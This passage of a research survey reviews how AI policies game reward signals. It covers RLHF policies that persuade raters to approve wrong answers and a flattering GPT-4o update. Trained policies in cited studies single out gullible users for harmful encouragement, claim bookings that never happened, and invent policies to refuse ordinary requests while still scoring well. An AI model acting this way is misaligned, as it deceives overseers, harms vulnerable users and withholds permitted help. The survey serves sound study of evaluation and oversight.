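In this formula, $\rho$ is the correlation between scores and true results across the candidate plans, $\sigma$ is the spread of the true results, and $s$ is how far the planner shifts its weights. With $\rho=0.07$, a search that raises the score by one standard deviation raises the true result by only 0.07 of a standard deviation. A harder search can do worse, because the correlation may turn negative among the plans with the highest scores.

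The experiment also produced a pair of nearly equal judges. A second reward model, trained on camera images and the same 500 comparisons, had a held-out accuracy of 87%, but hard search with it opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs.

The most accurate reward model, at 97%, learned from 300 comparisons that one of the researchers made, but hard search with it never opened the drawer in 20 runs. This is probably because the researcher had marked 55 of the pairs as too close to call. When Bakshi and Bose ordered every pair by its true result, including those 55, hard search succeeded in 6 of 10 runs. The planner mostly chooses between similar plans, so its reward model needs to learn from the close comparisons that people tend to skip. Benchmarks can miss this weakness because they often leave out ties, as Frick and colleagues did when they measured accuracy on human votes.

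Labeling the planner's own movements helped. When half of the 500 comparisons came from those movements, hard search opened the drawer in 8 of 10 runs. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to keep checking the reward model on the policy's latest answers. The experiments used simulated robots and small reward models, so the figures won't apply to language models, but a policy that moves away from its starting point creates the same problem.

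### Which exploits lower a checkable score

A program that checks answers can detect an exploit only if the exploit changes whether the answers are right. Degenerate text usually does, because a policy that fills its answers with a phrase the judge overrates will stop solving problems. A policy will also stop solving problems if the judge prefers quick, confident replies and the policy skips difficult steps as a result. Exploits like these may explain the Codeforces decline and part of the RRM-32B collapse, although neither team identified the habit responsible.

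Flattery and padding can leave the score unchanged, because a correct solution remains correct if the policy first praises the question or adds three unnecessary paragraphs at the end. Padding can lower the score if it pushes the final answer past a length limit, and flattery can lower it if the policy agrees with a wrong answer that the user suggests. But standard math problems don't include wrong suggestions from a user, so they don't test for that kind of agreement.

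The experiments with Qwen3 judges can't confirm this distinction, because none of them measured flattery and the length rule limited padding. But earlier results are consistent with it. In experiments by Bhaskar and colleagues, self-praise became much more common while MATH-500 scores rose slightly, and *ODIN* found almost no difference on MMLU between two policies that people could easily tell apart.

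A test with checkable answers would expose a reward model that scored answers only by length. Frick and colleagues included such a baseline, and it picked the correct answer only 46% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A more realistic reward model gives higher scores to both correct answers and longer ones. It can do well on the same test, and a policy trained with it can get better at math while its answers grow longer.

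## Human approval that rose without correctness, and the dispute over it

Padding and flattery can leave a checkable score unchanged, but a task with an answer key can still reveal exploitation if people also grade the answers without seeing the key. Comparing their grades with the key shows how often they approved wrong answers. Wen and colleagues made this comparison before and after RLHF, on reading questions and programming problems. After RLHF, people approved the answers more often, but accuracy hardly improved.

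Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the team's code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), they argue that faults in the setup may have caused much of the effect. Their critique appeared in the blog track of ICLR, the machine learning conference that published the original paper a year earlier.

### Two tasks with an answer key

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept two options per question, the correct one and the wrong one that had received the most votes. The policy, a version of Llama-2-7B, had to choose an option and argue for it. The programming problems came from the APPS benchmark, and a DeepSeek coding model of similar size wrote the solutions.

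The team trained two policies on the reading task, each with its own reward model. The task-specific reward model learned from people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions. The general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models. For programming, the reward depended only on the two simplest unit tests.

For the reading task, the team recruited 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes to read the passage, the question and the policy's argument and decide which option was right. Ten engineering and computer science students rated the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts, did not know which policy had produced an answer, and never saw the same question twice. The team had dropped people who did badly or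 cheated in a trial round, so these were fairly careful raters by the standards of commercial labeling.

### More approval and more mistakes

The results cover 250 questions from each dataset. Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups.

| Task and reward | Approval (points) | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
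| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that raters approve:

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{\text{wrong answers that raters approved}}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both the starting policy and the trained policy got wrong. Each reading question had two options, so both policies must have picked the same wrong one, and only their arguments differed. The rise from 41.0% to 65.1% therefore means that training made the arguments for the same wrong answers more convincing. This measures overseer exploitation more directly than a gap between two reward models does, because the answer key shows which evaluator was mistaken.

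The programming comparison is looser, since one wrong program can be closer to working than another. In one example, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the starting policy's passed none, so the trained policy's arguably deserved a better impression. In another, the trained policy's program passed fewer of the benchmark's tests than the other program (26.8% against 58.3%) but passed every test the rater wrote.

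A false positive rate can also rise because raters become more lenient in general. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), a study of AI judges, includes both correct and incorrect answers to distinguish a judge that has become more lenient from one that has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The figures from Wen and colleagues allow a rough version of the same check. Let $a$ be the change in approval and $e$ the change in the evaluators' error rate. If correctness stays constant, the share of all answers that are wrong but approved changes by $(a+e)/2$, and the share that are right but rejected changes by $(e-a)/2$.

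| Task and reward | Wrong but approved (points) | Right but rejected (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +10.8 | +4.8 |
| Reading, general reward model | +8.4 | −1.0 |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.4 | about 0 |

More lenient raters would have rejected fewer right answers. The raters instead rejected more of them with the task-specific reward model, and about the same number in the other two setups. So they probably did get worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Correctness was not perfectly constant, but a one-point change would shift these figures by only half a point.

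The raters on the reading task were weak judges from the start. An error rate of 42.9% on a two-way choice is only slightly better than guessing, and 58.5% is worse, although this partly reflects a rule that counted "not sure" as disapproval. Hardly anyone can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes. The experiment measures how easily a policy can mislead hurried people, and its results may not apply to people with more time.

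The false positive rate also depends on fewer than the full 250 questions, since the team's sampling method implies that both policies were wrong on about 100. If each of those answers got one verdict, the margin of error on the 24-point rise is about 13 points either way. The direction is fairly secure, since between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setup, made more errors on the trained policy's answers. Less effort doesn't explain the rise, since programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

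Both reading policies made up evidence, but the starting policy's evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and its arguments could switch from one option to the other, while the trained policy's arguments were consistent. On a question about open-access journals, the trained policy supported a wrong answer with fabricated economic statistics, which the rater then cited as a reason to agree. In the coding task, programs from the trained policy had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them hard to check by reading. Raters wrote a few simple tests instead, and wrong programs often passed them all.

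Wen and colleagues also trained policies with the true reward, which rewarded only correct answers. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than under the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made wrong answers persuasive. Approval rose only slightly or even fell with the true reward, so a developer who looked only at approval would have preferred the worse policies trained with the flawed rewards. The weaker approval was partly because the true reward did not encourage the reading policy to explain its choices well.

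### A reward model that never saw the story

The original paper describes the misleading behavior as an unintended result of "a standard RLHF pipeline", whereas earlier experiments had mostly prompted or trained models to deceive. The distinction matters for detection because a classifier that reads a model's internal activations recognized planted sabotage in another model almost perfectly but did little better than chance on these policies.

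Chandna and colleagues dispute that the pipeline was standard. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they note that this has happened in products trained on user ratings. But they argue that this experiment provides little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF leads models to mislead people.

During reinforcement learning, the two reward models for the reading task received the question, the two options, and the policy's answer and argument, but not the story. Without the story, a reward model can't tell a real quotation from an invented one, so it can only score how plausible the argument sounds. The task-specific reward model was also trained on examples that left out the story.

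The policy also saw only a small part of each passage, because the code cut its input off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions. By that check, 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions could not be answered. GPT-4o was a reasonable choice for this because it got more than 90% of the questions right with the full text.

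A policy in this position mostly has to guess. The starting policy that Wen and colleagues released chose option B 88.5% of the time. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their policies settled on a single letter for about 98% of answers.

The flat accuracy on the reading task was therefore close to inevitable, which undermines half of the original finding. However, training with the true reward did raise correctness. If that run used the same shortened stories, the policy could still learn something, perhaps from the questions that remained answerable or from the wording of the options. GPT-4o had to decide whether the shortened text settled a question "unambiguously", and text that failed this test could still allow a better-than-even guess.

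The programming task had milder faults. The experiment's code shortened roughly a third of the problem descriptions and capped programs at 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. Chandna and colleagues ran no new training on this task. In the version of their critique on the discussion forum LessWrong, they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect on the programming task.

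### The repaired experiment

Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three setups, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Llama 2 can't process texts that long, so they switched to Llama-3.1-8B. They also had the policy reason before choosing an option and rewrote the reward model's instructions. To guard against fabricated evidence, the new prompts provide for a checker that marks which quotations match the story.

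They then ran an ablation, a test that removes one change to see what it contributed. They kept the new model and prompts but withheld the story from the reward model and again shortened it for the policy.

| Setup | Story available | Accuracy | Reward up while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Llama 2) | Start only for the policy, none for the reward model | about 52% → 50% | Yes |
| Ablation (Llama 3.1, new prompts) | As in the original | Stayed near chance | No |
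| Repaired (Llama 3.1, new prompts) | Full story for both | 49% → 72% | No |

The 23-point gain is good evidence that a policy with enough information can earn reward by answering correctly. But part of the gain may come from learning to finish an answer, much as better formatting explained part of the gain in some of the math experiments. A training curve in the appendix starts at 36%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, and more answers reached the length limit before stating a choice early in training than later.

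The ablation shows that access to the story made most of the difference to accuracy, but not that the missing story caused the reward hacking. Without the story, accuracy stopped improving, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. This contradicts the critique's own claim that the hacking was "entirely due" to the missing information. Either the newer model or the new prompts must have been enough to remove the pattern. Chandna and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate these two changes, but reply, fairly, that an effect that disappears with either one is fragile.

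Their test for reward hacking is also narrower than the original claim, because it requires accuracy to fall while the reward rises. It would miss a policy whose accuracy stays at chance while it learns to argue more persuasively, which is essentially what Wen and colleagues reported.

Chandna and colleagues did not run a new human study, which is the only way to settle whether the repaired policy misled people less. They argue that a policy must exploit its reward model before it can exploit people, so a run with no reward hacking gives little cause for concern. But a policy can become more persuasive as it becomes more accurate. The repaired policy still got 28% of its answers wrong, and nobody knows how convincing the wrong ones were.

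Suppose they were as convincing as the original policy's. Raters would then have approved 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterward. As a share of all answers, the ones that were wrong but approved would go from

$$0.51\times 46.7\%\approx 23.8\%\quad\text{to}\quad 0.28\times 70.2\%\approx 19.7\%$$

People would accept fewer false answers overall, although each false answer would be more likely to fool them. That is probably progress for casual reading questions, but someone who relies on a reviewer to catch rare, serious errors would have reason to worry.

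The repair was expensive for an academic team, which partly explains the gaps. Each run took eight A100 graphics processors about three days.

### The reply

Wen and colleagues answered in a section of the LessWrong version. They describe the study as a "model organism", a system that researchers build with a known flaw to observe the consequences. They write that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, but that they had not designed the policies to deceive human raters, and had not prompted them to deceive, trained them on examples of deception, or explicitly rewarded it. A hackable reward does not by itself make the resulting behavior intentional, since ordinary preference models are hackable too.

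They defend the missing story as a simulation of real supervision, in which people lack the time to check long documents. They add that shortened inputs are common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, even if the leading labs can.

The point about intention is reasonable, because nobody told these policies to fool the raters, and the programs fooled people who checked them with tests that had played no part in training. The defense of realism is weaker. The human raters could consult the passage, though only for three minutes, while the reward model did not have the passage to check answers against. According to Chandna and colleagues, the judges in the earlier work that inspired this design also lacked the passage, but they had help from debates or from a tool that verified quotations.

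Calling the study a model organism also fits poorly with the original paper, which contrasts its "standard, innocuous practices" with experiments that use rewards designed to be hacked. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the story, so Chandna and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they say that the paper never mentions the missing information. But the table also omits the story from the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it, so a reader could not have recognized the reward model's lack of the story as a deliberate choice.

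Despite the critique, the finding that people approved more wrong answers after training still holds, whatever led the policies to produce those answers. But the reading task does not support the claim that a standard pipeline produces this effect, because both the reward model and the policy lacked the information that would have made honest answers rewarding. The programming result is stronger evidence, because the policy usually had the whole problem and could have earned its reward with a correct program. Even there, the reward was a deliberately shallow check, so the 18.3-point rise is a poor estimate of what a good reward model would cause.

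Other experiments that don't depend on this code support the general mechanism. In *RLHS* (2025), satisfaction ratings rose steadily during RLHF while the true usefulness of the advice fell sharply. For example, the policy learned to claim falsely that a product had the 8K resolution a customer wanted. Usefulness improved when evaluators instead gave feedback only after a simulation of the advice's consequences. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language became more common. Both studies use a marketplace scenario in which an assistant advises shoppers, so they are not fully independent of each other.

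### Using the answer key to test the raters

In the original reading experiment, training left accuracy about the same but raised human approval by 6 to 9 points. A developer who saw only one of these results would not have noticed a problem. Detecting it requires checking the same answers against both the answer key and human judgments, so that answers people approved but the key marks wrong can be counted.

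Most training reports use a checkable task to score the policy, but this method uses the answer key mainly to test the people who grade the policy. A developer can apply it to any benchmark with known answers by hiding the key from raters and giving them the same time and tools as the usual labelers. It would help to include answers from before and after training, with enough correct ones to detect a change in leniency. The original study took 150 hours of human work, which is modest next to the cost of training a large model but far more than an automatic benchmark needs.

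Given the dispute, researchers also need to check that the policy could have answered correctly at all. If it lacked the necessary information, flat accuracy cannot show whether the reward favors persuasion over truth. One check is to train a second policy with the true reward, though reading a sample of the exact inputs takes less work. Chandna and colleagues became suspicious only when they noticed that their policies kept choosing the same letter.

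The method can't grade advice or emotional support, because these have no answer key. A high false positive rate on reading questions shows that a policy can get false claims past a particular group of raters, and it could probably mislead the same raters about a career or a marriage. A low rate is weaker evidence that they would judge advice well, because raters who catch a wrong answer about a short story may still enjoy being told that their business plan is brilliant.

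## A ChatGPT update that passed its tests and flattered its users

Praise of that kind became a public problem in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The exchange Lambert quotes, with the self-described prophet, comes from this version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger. ChatGPT answered, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

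OpenAI reviewed the update in several ways before release, and most of the results looked good. Its account describes both the reward that probably caused the flattery and the tests that didn't catch it, which companies rarely publish together. But the account includes no scores, and OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment.

### A reward from thumbs

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also press thumbs-up when a chatbot agrees with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy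 in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Some invented numbers show how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the primary reward gives a frank answer 1.0 point more than a flattering one. One change shifts the balance by 0.6 toward flattery, and another shifts it by 0.5. With either change alone, the frank answer still wins, but with both the difference is

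$$1.0-0.6-0.5=-0.1$$

Flattery now receives slightly more reward, and reinforcement learning can turn a slight advantage into a strong tendency. OpenAI hasn't published the real reward weights. It did evaluate the combined model before launch, so testing the changes separately can't be the whole explanation.

### Four kinds of review

Before a launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations on fixed sets of prompts, covering math, coding, chat performance and personality. Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". The safety evaluations were mostly for direct harm by malicious users, with some tests on subjects like suicide and health. Finally, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one.

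The table applies the three conditions from the first section. OpenAI doesn't use these terms, so the entries are inferences from its description.

| Review | Outcome | Coverage | Sensitivity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline math and coding | Looked good | Lacking | Lacking | Met where a program checks the answer |
| Offline chat and personality | Generally looked good | Too narrow | No score for sycophancy | Unknown |
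| Safety evaluations | Did not stop the launch | Partial | Aimed at other harms | Unknown |
| A/B test | Users seemed to like the model | Good, but brief | Flattery could raise the score | Lacking |
| Expert testers | Some felt the model was slightly off | Partial | Partial | Met |

The math and coding results were probably accurate, but they didn't measure flattery. The A/B test's failure is more instructive because the test used real people with real requests. It counted thumbs-up clicks, which the model had already been rewarded for in training. It also counted side-by-side preferences and usage, but people who enjoy flattery may well prefer flattering answers and use the model more.

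Experiments published in *Science* in March 2026 support this suspicion. Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and four colleagues at Stanford ran them with 2,405 people, according to *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on AI flattery. After one conversation with a flattering AI, participants were surer they were in the right and less willing to apologize or make up. In one exploratory measure, the share who apologized or admitted fault was 50% instead of 75%. Yet participants trusted the flattering AI more and were keener to use it again, so an A/B test that measures only what users like would favor such a model.

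The expert testers came closest to catching the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but nobody explicitly flagged it during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. No deployment test tracked sycophancy either, although OpenAI had research projects on related problems such as emotional reliance. The company therefore had to weigh the testers' vague unease against good test scores. It released the update on the strength of the scores, which it now describes as "the wrong call".

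The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behavior, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI responded quickly, but ordinary users had exposed the flaw, in a product that 500 million people used each week.

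### Simulated users who reward bad advice

We can't tell from OpenAI's account whether the thumbs signal alone would have been enough to cause the flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied such a signal in isolation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by language models, which rated the conversations. They trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations as good and bad examples, then repeated the cycle with the updated model. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it suits thumbs data better than methods that need pairs of answers.

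The researchers built four kinds of conversation. In one, people described a temptation, such as a return to heroin, and liked being encouraged. In another, they asked for help with a booking, but the tool failed and they couldn't see the error message. In the third they wanted advice on a risky action, and in the fourth they talked about politics. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training in all four. The policy told a chef in recovery to take "a small hit" before a critic's visit, and it confirmed restaurant reservations that didn't exist. Many of these users got the encouragement they wanted, whereas Wen and colleagues' raters were fooled about facts.

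The team then changed the temptation setting so that only 2% of users responded well to harmful encouragement. The policy received a short memory of each user, with traits such as "gullible" or "independent". It learned to behave properly with most users and to give harmful encouragement to the susceptible ones. In one pair of conversations, a user named Mateo sent the same message about losing his temper at work and at home. The policy gave the "independent" Mateo advice on finding the causes of his anger, but told the "gullible" Mateo that his staff and family were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

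Williams and colleagues ran two public sycophancy tests and one toxicity test on the trained policies. Higher scores are worse.

| Policy | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Temptation, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Temptation, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Temptation, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
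| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Risky actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The tests did react somewhat to the policies trained on politics and on universally susceptible users. They didn't react at all to the policy that lied about bookings, and the policy that learned to promote risky actions scored better than before. In the 2% case, even a benchmark with the right mix of users would have struggled. If the policy behaved badly with every susceptible user and perfectly with everyone else, an average on a scale from 0 to 1 would rise by only

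$$0.02\times 1=0.02$$

The fourth row is the most worrying. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data more than halved the score on the first sycophancy test but did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. A developer who tracked only the public tests would have concluded that the problem was solved.

Filtering helped more, though unevenly. GPT-4o-mini checked conversations before training and removed those it classified as harmful. In the booking setting, this stopped the policy from falsely claiming that reservations had succeeded, but the policy learned to talk people out of booking instead, which the filter had difficulty detecting. For example, when a user was unsure about subtitles at a film festival, the policy agreed that they could be tiring and suggested trying a trailer first.

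The researchers simulated these users and instructed them to reward bad advice, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would do so. But it shows that training can teach a model to single out the few susceptible users, even if nobody intends it. The GPT-4o update also combined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with memory. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

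### Flips, objections and false theorems

Researchers now have several ways to test for sycophancy. They may state an opinion and see whether the model moves toward it, or ask for feedback on the same text twice, once as a user who likes it and once as a user who doesn't. In a pushback test, the user objects after the model answers. In a false-premise test, the question contains a mistake. Results from one kind of test often don't carry over to another.

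Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, showed this for two kinds of pushback. They asked eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google whether the action in a short moral story was wrong, then added one line from the user and asked again. Models sometimes change their answers without any pressure, so the researchers also repeated each conversation without the user's line:

$$\text{effect}=\text{flip rate with the line}-\text{flip rate without it}$$

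Some lines stated the opposite opinion, and others questioned the answer without taking a side. Across ten of the models, the rankings under the two kinds of line had an average correlation of −0.01, so a model's resistance to one barely predicts its resistance to the other. The table shows the effects in percentage points.

| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User questions the answer |
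|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

The average also depends on how clear-cut the stories are. On the ten stories where Sonnet 5's own verdict had been least settled, a stated opinion raised its flip rate by 91.7 points. People tend to ask for advice when a question is hard to settle, so an average over mostly easy cases probably understates the problem. But a flip on a moral question isn't necessarily a mistake. Arithmetic answers can be checked, and on those problems one model recalculated under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work.

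Most pushback tests stop after a few objections. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a stubborn, mistaken user for up to 25 turns. They used 100 questions that each assumed a false claim, such as that stoplights detect cars by weight, and another 100 that each assumed a stereotype. A run counted as a collapse when the tested model stated the false claim or stereotype as true.

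| Model | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

A few of the collapses on false facts, between 2 and 8 points depending on the model, were due to ignorance, because the model had never given the right answer. Ignorance explains little of the rest. In models with readable reasoning, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses that the team analyzed. In the stoplight conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. Few real users argue for 25 turns, so the five-turn figures are closer to ordinary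 use. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers, including its own, though its judgments matched a human's on 88 of 100 sampled turns.

Math tests can also detect sycophancy if the user is wrong about the math. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) used GPT-5 mini to turn problems from 2025 competitions into plausible but false statements. For example, a problem to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root became one to prove that it has none. A former International Mathematical Olympiad medalist checked and refined the results, which left 504 problems. A model counted as sycophantic if it missed the flaw and "proved" the false statement.

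GPT-5 had the lowest sycophancy rate of the ten models tested, at 29.0%. Models that solved more of the original problems were generally less sycophantic, with a correlation of −0.62. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, which would have scored about the same on an ordinary math benchmark because they solved 48.2% and 48.4% of the original problems, had sycophancy rates of 37.5% and 70.2%.

Some of these failures reflect a lack of skill rather than sycophancy. On proof problems, GPT-5 accepted 47.7% of the false statements when it had failed to prove the original version, compared with 21.5% when it had succeeded. The lower figure is the better estimate of sycophancy because it covers problems where the model had shown it could do the mathematics. Newer models may do much better on all of these problems.

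### Reward models that favor agreement

Reward models are part of the problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested an answer. The test included only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion, so a lack of knowledge couldn't explain why it favored the user's answer. The table shows how often each model did so.

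| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

Ideally the first column would be 0% and the second 100%. Skywork-Llama-8B led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, yet it preferred the user's wrong answer almost a third of the time. It belongs to the same Skywork series that Chang and colleagues used for *Rufus-Air*.

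Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by finding a direction in the reward model's activations that corresponded to agreement and subtracting it. The same technique worked for length and overconfidence, but here it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other damage. This makes sense, because users are often right, and a reward model that ignored their views would be worse. The study covers only questions with known answers. It also doesn't show how much of the bias a chatbot would pick up, because the team didn't train policies with these reward models.

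*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measured the incentive to agree with users on individual prompts. For each prompt that contained a user's mistaken view, the researchers sampled 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, then compared the average rewards. The agreeing answers had the higher average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. A reward model can therefore favor honest answers overall and still train a model to flatter users on a large minority of requests. The reward models in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, which were about neutral toward agreement, didn't increase sycophancy, so the outcome depends on which reward model a developer uses.

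A reward model may learn to favor flattery even when the judge choosing between answers is instructed against it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma chose between answers using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. This reward model scored named qualities separately, so the researchers could see the weight and penalize sycophancy instead. The change made the trained policies less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

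Sycophancy may also come from parts of training that don't involve a reward model. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. The habit of dropping an answer when the user objects was largely absent before post-training and present in every version after it. Post-training includes imitation of example answers as well as preference training, so fixing only the reward model may not remove the habit.

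### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat behavior problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

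Some of this is visible in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three months later, which has a section on sycophancy. On a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and the reasoning version 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests of the standard model, sycophancy in randomly sampled answers was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users. The baseline was the current GPT-4o, not the version that OpenAI had withdrawn, so the improvement goes beyond undoing the April mistake.

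OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, and it doesn't say whether a different grader produced these figures. If the same grader did, the model may partly have learned what that grader overlooks. The A/B result has better coverage because it comes from real traffic, but it could have the same problem.

OpenAI has kept adding checks. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it took recent conversations with an earlier model, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and automatically labeled the behavior in the results. This tests the model on real user requests without relying on thumbs-up ratings. In August 2026, OpenAI published safety evaluations, including some on mental health, for an incremental ChatGPT update, the kind of release it had once considered too small to announce. With GPT-6 Astra, it introduced an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use, although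 the stated purpose is to guard against harmful actions by the model, not to detect flattery.

Outside tests show mixed results. In Tang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Terra resisted stubborn users better than its three commercial rivals did, but it still gave in on 65% of the false facts. In Huang and Zhang's study, stated opinions swayed GPT-5 mini, from the first generation after the incident, more than any other model tested. Neither study tested the withdrawn GPT-4o, and neither can separate the effects of a stricter launch process from those of better training. More direct evidence would be a release that OpenAI delayed because of poor sycophancy test results or expert testers' concerns, despite good A/B test results.

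Anthropic's results show why a single reported improvement is hard to interpret. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are needlessly discouraging or moralizing. In Huang and Zhang's tests, Sonnet 5 was much steadier than Sonnet 4.6 when users merely questioned its answer, but a stated opinion moved it almost nine times as much.

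An average over all conversations can also hide high rates of sycophancy on particular topics. Willison, in *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*, quotes an Anthropic analysis of people asking Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

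## A model that ranked near the top of a chat benchmark by refusing to answer

An average score can hide sycophancy because many conversations contain none, but a chat benchmark can also miss a failure that affects nearly every answer. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small chatbot that scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5. The chatbot had learned to refuse requests, invent a policy that forbade them, and praise its own refusals.

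The team, from Meta and Yale, built this model unintentionally while studying whether judges that reason before scoring an answer are better for training than judges that score it immediately.

### Judges trained to imitate a stronger judge

The experiment has the same design as the one by Gao and colleagues, but its reference judge is a language model, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b. This model scored answers to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9. The team used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

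The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, which is called distillation. They then practiced with reinforcement learning. If the reference judge had given a score of $s$ and the small judge predicted $\hat{s}$, it earned

$$1-\frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

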